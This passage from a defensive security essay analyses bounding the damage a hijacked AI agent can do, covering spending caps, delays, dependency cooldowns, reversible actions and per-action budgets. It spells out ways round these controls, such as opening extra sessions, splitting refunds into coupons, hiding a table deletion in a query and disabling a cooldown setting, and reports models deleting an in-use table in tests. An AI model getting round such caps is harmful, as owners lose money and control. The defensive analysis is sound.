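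This cap fails if the agent can open another session. An attacker who opens k sessions can spend k times the limit, and one who also chooses the limits can empty the wallet. AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* therefore assigns creating sessions and making payments to separate roles, neither of which can do both. AWS warns that a caller with both permissions "can bypass payment limits by creating new sessions with elevated budgets". The spending limit is also optional, and a session without one is limited only in time.

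Stripe lets a business give each agent its own virtual card. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a limit on a cardholder applies across all of that cardholder's cards, so an agent can't get around it by obtaining a second card. But according to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a business can also let an agent create cardholders. A new cardholder's spending total would presumably start at zero. The owner should not give the spending agent that power or the key that changes the limits.

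Stripe's limits are also less exact than they look:

- The running total can lag by up to 30 seconds. An attacker who makes 30 charges a minute could make about 15 extra charges before the total catches up.
- Daily limits restart at midnight UTC, so an attack that begins shortly before midnight can use two days' money within minutes.
- Merchants can add tips and fees later, even if these take the total over the limit.

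A low limit on each charge also limits the excess. With a $100 limit per charge, the 15 extra charges would cost at most $1,500.

A cap also has to come from someone other than the agent. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a payment token for which the agent sets the maximum amount. This protects the buyer from a seller who tries to overcharge, but not from a hijacked agent, which can set a higher maximum.

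### Delays before an action takes effect

A cap still allows some damage. A delay can prevent all of it, if somebody discovers the attack in time. Suppose each action takes effect only after W minutes, and the owner cancels everything still pending when the attack comes to light after R minutes. Only actions that the attacker began more than W minutes earlier take effect, so the bound becomes

D ≤ h × min(N, r × max(0, min(T, R − W)), B)

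For the release agent's baseline token, R is 150 minutes. A two-hour delay would not protect any of the 300 packages, because the attacker can poison them all in ten minutes and releases from the attacker's first 30 minutes would still go through. A three-hour delay would block every poisoned release.

The issuer or operator of a service can impose a delay on everybody. npm now puts accounts it considers high-impact into read-only mode for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code, as InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* reports. This gives the real owner time to object to a takeover. The delay doesn't affect an attacker who steals a publishing token and leaves the account's settings alone.

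Programmers on Hacker News disagreed about how long the freeze should last. One pointed out that maintainers travel and that attackers often strike on Fridays. Another suggested measuring how long maintainers take to respond and setting the freeze just above that. A third had bought the expired domain of a package author's email address for eight dollars, which made a password reset possible. That programmer doubted that a 72-hour freeze would have made any difference.

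Recipients can also impose a delay on themselves. With a dependency cooldown, a package manager refuses releases younger than a set age. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes how pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv added such features in 2025 and 2026. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days before proposing an ordinary new version.

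A cooldown protects only the people who use it, but they may be a large share of the potential victims. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. The rest were safer because they were set to a particular version.

Recent versions of pnpm apply a one-day cooldown by default, but they install a younger release if no suitable one is old enough. If a user sets the cooldown explicitly, pnpm makes no such exception. In uv, a project can keep the setting in its own configuration file, so a coding agent with permission to edit that file can switch the cooldown off.

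### Twelve attacks replayed

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how much a cooldown would have helped in real attacks. It reconstructs 12 incidents, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The incidents range from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios, a widely used JavaScript package, in March 2026. The 41 malicious releases in the study stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours.

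A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41. Santos-Grueiro also counted how many of 4,229 malicious npm versions listed in security advisories had an advisory within a given time.

| Length of the wait | Reconstructed releases kept out, of 41 | Listed npm versions with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

The percentages probably understate the benefit, because an advisory often appears after the registry has removed the release. But both columns include only attacks that somebody noticed, and a cooldown gives no protection against a malicious release that nobody discovers.

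Most of the benefit comes from the first day of waiting. Waiting a week would have kept out only four more of the reconstructed releases than waiting a day, and the remaining one has no known removal time.

The study mainly examines a different defence, an optional pnpm rule that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for an earlier release of the same package, for example because provenance is missing. The rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. It can't protect a package that never had such evidence, and only 17.5% of the attacked packages in the advisories had any before the attack. Santos-Grueiro also found that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence, because pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not whether it comes from the right repository.

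The rule flags all five releases that a one-day cooldown would have missed, so in theory the two defences together would have stopped all 41. However, nobody has direct evidence that those five releases lacked provenance. Santos-Grueiro inferred it from other facts about the incidents.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. With it switched on, pnpm 10 could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of these failures. A maintainer published this security fix for an older version of semver by hand in 2023, without the provenance that newer versions already had, so pnpm reported it as a possible takeover. The rule blocked a security fix for uuid for the same reason, and the project had to publish it again through its trusted publisher five days later.

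A cooldown would have delayed these fixes only while they were new, but the evidence rule can block a fix for years, until users make an exception or the project publishes a replacement.

### Security fixes and free riders

A three-day cooldown also delays fixes, so attackers who are already exploiting a flaw get three more days. According to PyPI, Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, therefore skip the cooldown for security updates by default. They can do this only after somebody has published an advisory, so a fix released without one waits like any other version.

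Many projects already update so late that a short cooldown would add little delay. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java software, found that many projects adopted security releases very late even when they used Dependabot. A cooldown would mainly delay projects that normally update within hours.

A second objection, which Paterson makes in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, is that people who wait depend on others to install a release first and suffer the consequences. If everybody waited three days, nobody would be hurt on the first day, but perhaps nobody would notice the attack either. LWN, a news site about free software, quotes Paterson's view that such an arrangement can't last "as a sensible or moral system".

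In terms of the damage bound, the objection is that increasing W may also increase R. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, which supports Paterson. In the AntV attack, however, automated scanners flagged the malicious versions within minutes, and scanners don't rely on reports from victims. William Woodruff, quoted in Willison (2025), accepts that cooldowns won't stop every attacker but says they defeat most of the highly visible mass attacks. Cooldowns also take almost no effort to set up.

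Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new release before anyone can install it. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes packages wait between two and ten days before they enter its "testing" distribution. A queue protects all users equally, and they don't have to configure anything. It would still need a way to release urgent fixes early, which attackers would try to use. With no early users to report problems, the registry would also depend entirely on scanners and researchers.

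### Actions that the owner can undo

If nobody notices the attack before the delay ends, the owner may still be able to reverse the damage. Many actions have a reversible form, but using that form only helps if the agent's credentials don't also permit the final, irreversible step.

| Task | Reversible form | What the agent must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer an email | Save a draft | Send it |
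| Delete a file | Move it to a folder that keeps it for 30 days (soft deletion) | Empty the folder |
| Change a file | Save a new version and keep the old one | Delete old versions |
| Pay a supplier | Create a payment that the bank holds for a day | Release it early |

Reversibility lowers h, the harm of each action, but rarely to zero. If an attacker deletes 300 files and the owner restores them the next day, the harm is a day without the files plus the work of restoring them.

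Some actions are only partly reversible. Stripe gives a business 110 days after a card payment clears to dispute it, but the business may lose the dispute. A registry can remove a poisoned package, but not from machines that have already installed it.

Nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. An owner can replace a stolen password, which helps if the thief hasn't used it yet, but can't replace a customer's medical record. Limits on disclosure therefore have to act before the data leaves. For example, a database could let an agent read at most 100 customer records a day, or a mail server could hold an agent's messages to new recipients for an hour.

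### A price for each action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, combines a shared budget with reversible substitutes. The idea comes from insurance: a program between the agent and its tools estimates how much each action could cost and charges that price to a budget. The agent has no credentials of its own. Each request goes through three steps:

1. **Quote.** The program sorts the action into one of seven classes and finds its safe substitute. It estimates how much more harm the action could do than the substitute, and adds a safety margin. The result is the price.
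2. **Bind.** If the remaining budget covers the price, the program deducts it and issues a token for that action. Otherwise it carries out the substitute or asks a person.
3. **Commit.** The program that performs the action accepts the token only if the action and the relevant data are still the same. The token also states a maximum price, so it stops working if the action has become riskier since the quote.

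A change to a record becomes a dry run, which shows the change without making it. A large payment becomes a draft that waits for approval, and a table deletion becomes a note in a log. Agents with the same budget all draw on one ledger, so two of them can't spend the same money.

The budget limits the total loss with a stated probability. Suppose the amount deducted from the budget for action s is at least as large as the extra loss it causes, with probability at least 1 − αₛ. If the αₛ add up to no more than α, the chance that any deduction is too small is at most α, so the total loss stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − α. For 100 actions, each with a 0.05% chance of causing more extra loss than was deducted, that probability is at least 95%.

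The guarantee depends on the program counting enough units for each action, and a hijacker would look for actions it undercounts. Chen found two examples in an early version. In one, the program counted units for a $500 refund but none for coupons of up to $50, so an agent could give away the same $500 as ten coupons. In the other, an agent hid a command to delete a table inside a general-purpose database request. The program counted 230 units instead of 1,000 and carried out the deletion.

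Chen fixed the coupon problem by pricing the total, E, that one customer receives from one merchant over a period:

price = 1.5 × max(0, E − 50)

Ten coupons now count for 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as a single $500 refund and more than the test budget of 500. If the program checked them against the budget one by one, it would still issue seven, totaling 450. It therefore checks the whole set before issuing any.

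This fix leaves at least two gaps. An attacker could request the coupons one at a time without announcing the rest, and would presumably still get seven. The formula also excludes the first $50 given to each customer, so a hijacked agent could give $50 to each of 1,000 customers, a total of $50,000, unless a separate cap covered all customers together.

In live tests, three models worked on a database, and the program prevented the expected loss in all 30 runs with a budget of 500. With a budget of 6,500, enough to allow deleting a table, in every run two of the three models deleted a table that was still in use. A budget therefore doesn't prevent any single action that fits within it. None of these tests put an attacker in control of the agent. Chen also leaves stolen credentials and most data theft out of scope. The ledger deducts nothing for reading data, although a separate budget tracks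 it, so the scheme protects least against data theft, which can't be undone.

### The release agent with a daily cap

The maintainer in the release-agent example can add a cap without npm's help, by putting the account-wide token in a credential broker that counts releases. If the broker allows one release in any 24 hours, the bound is

D ≤ h × min(300, 30 × 150, 1) = h

The cap is easier to use than a grant for one task because the maintainer doesn't have to name the package in advance. But this also lets the attacker choose the most popular of the 300 packages. The cap protects more if the agent has already published that day's release, because the attacker has to wait until the next day.

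A daily cap also allows more damage the longer an attack goes unnoticed. The table compares an attack that the maintainer discovers after 150 minutes with one that lasts ten days. It assumes that the attacker can publish only through the broker, and that the maintainer cancels any pending release when they discover the attack.

| What the broker allows | Packages poisoned in 150 minutes | Packages poisoned in ten days |
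|---|---|---|
| Any number of releases | 300 | 300 |
| One release per calendar day | 1, or 2 if the attack spans midnight | 10 or 11 |
| One release in any 24 hours | 1 | 10 |
| One release in any 24 hours for each of 40 agent sessions | 40 | 300 |
| One release in any 24 hours, which the broker holds for a day | 0 | 9 |

The fourth row repeats the mistake AWS warns about. The broker has to keep one count for the whole account, however many sessions the agent opens.

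In the last row, the delay prevents all the damage from the shorter attack. But outside researchers can't examine a release while it waits in a private broker, and outsiders discovered the attacks on TanStack and LiteLLM. The maintainer would need to run a scanner on the queue, or at least receive an alert about each release through a channel the agent can't block. The maintainer also needs a way to publish an urgent fix after the agent has used up its daily release, such as by hand with a second factor.
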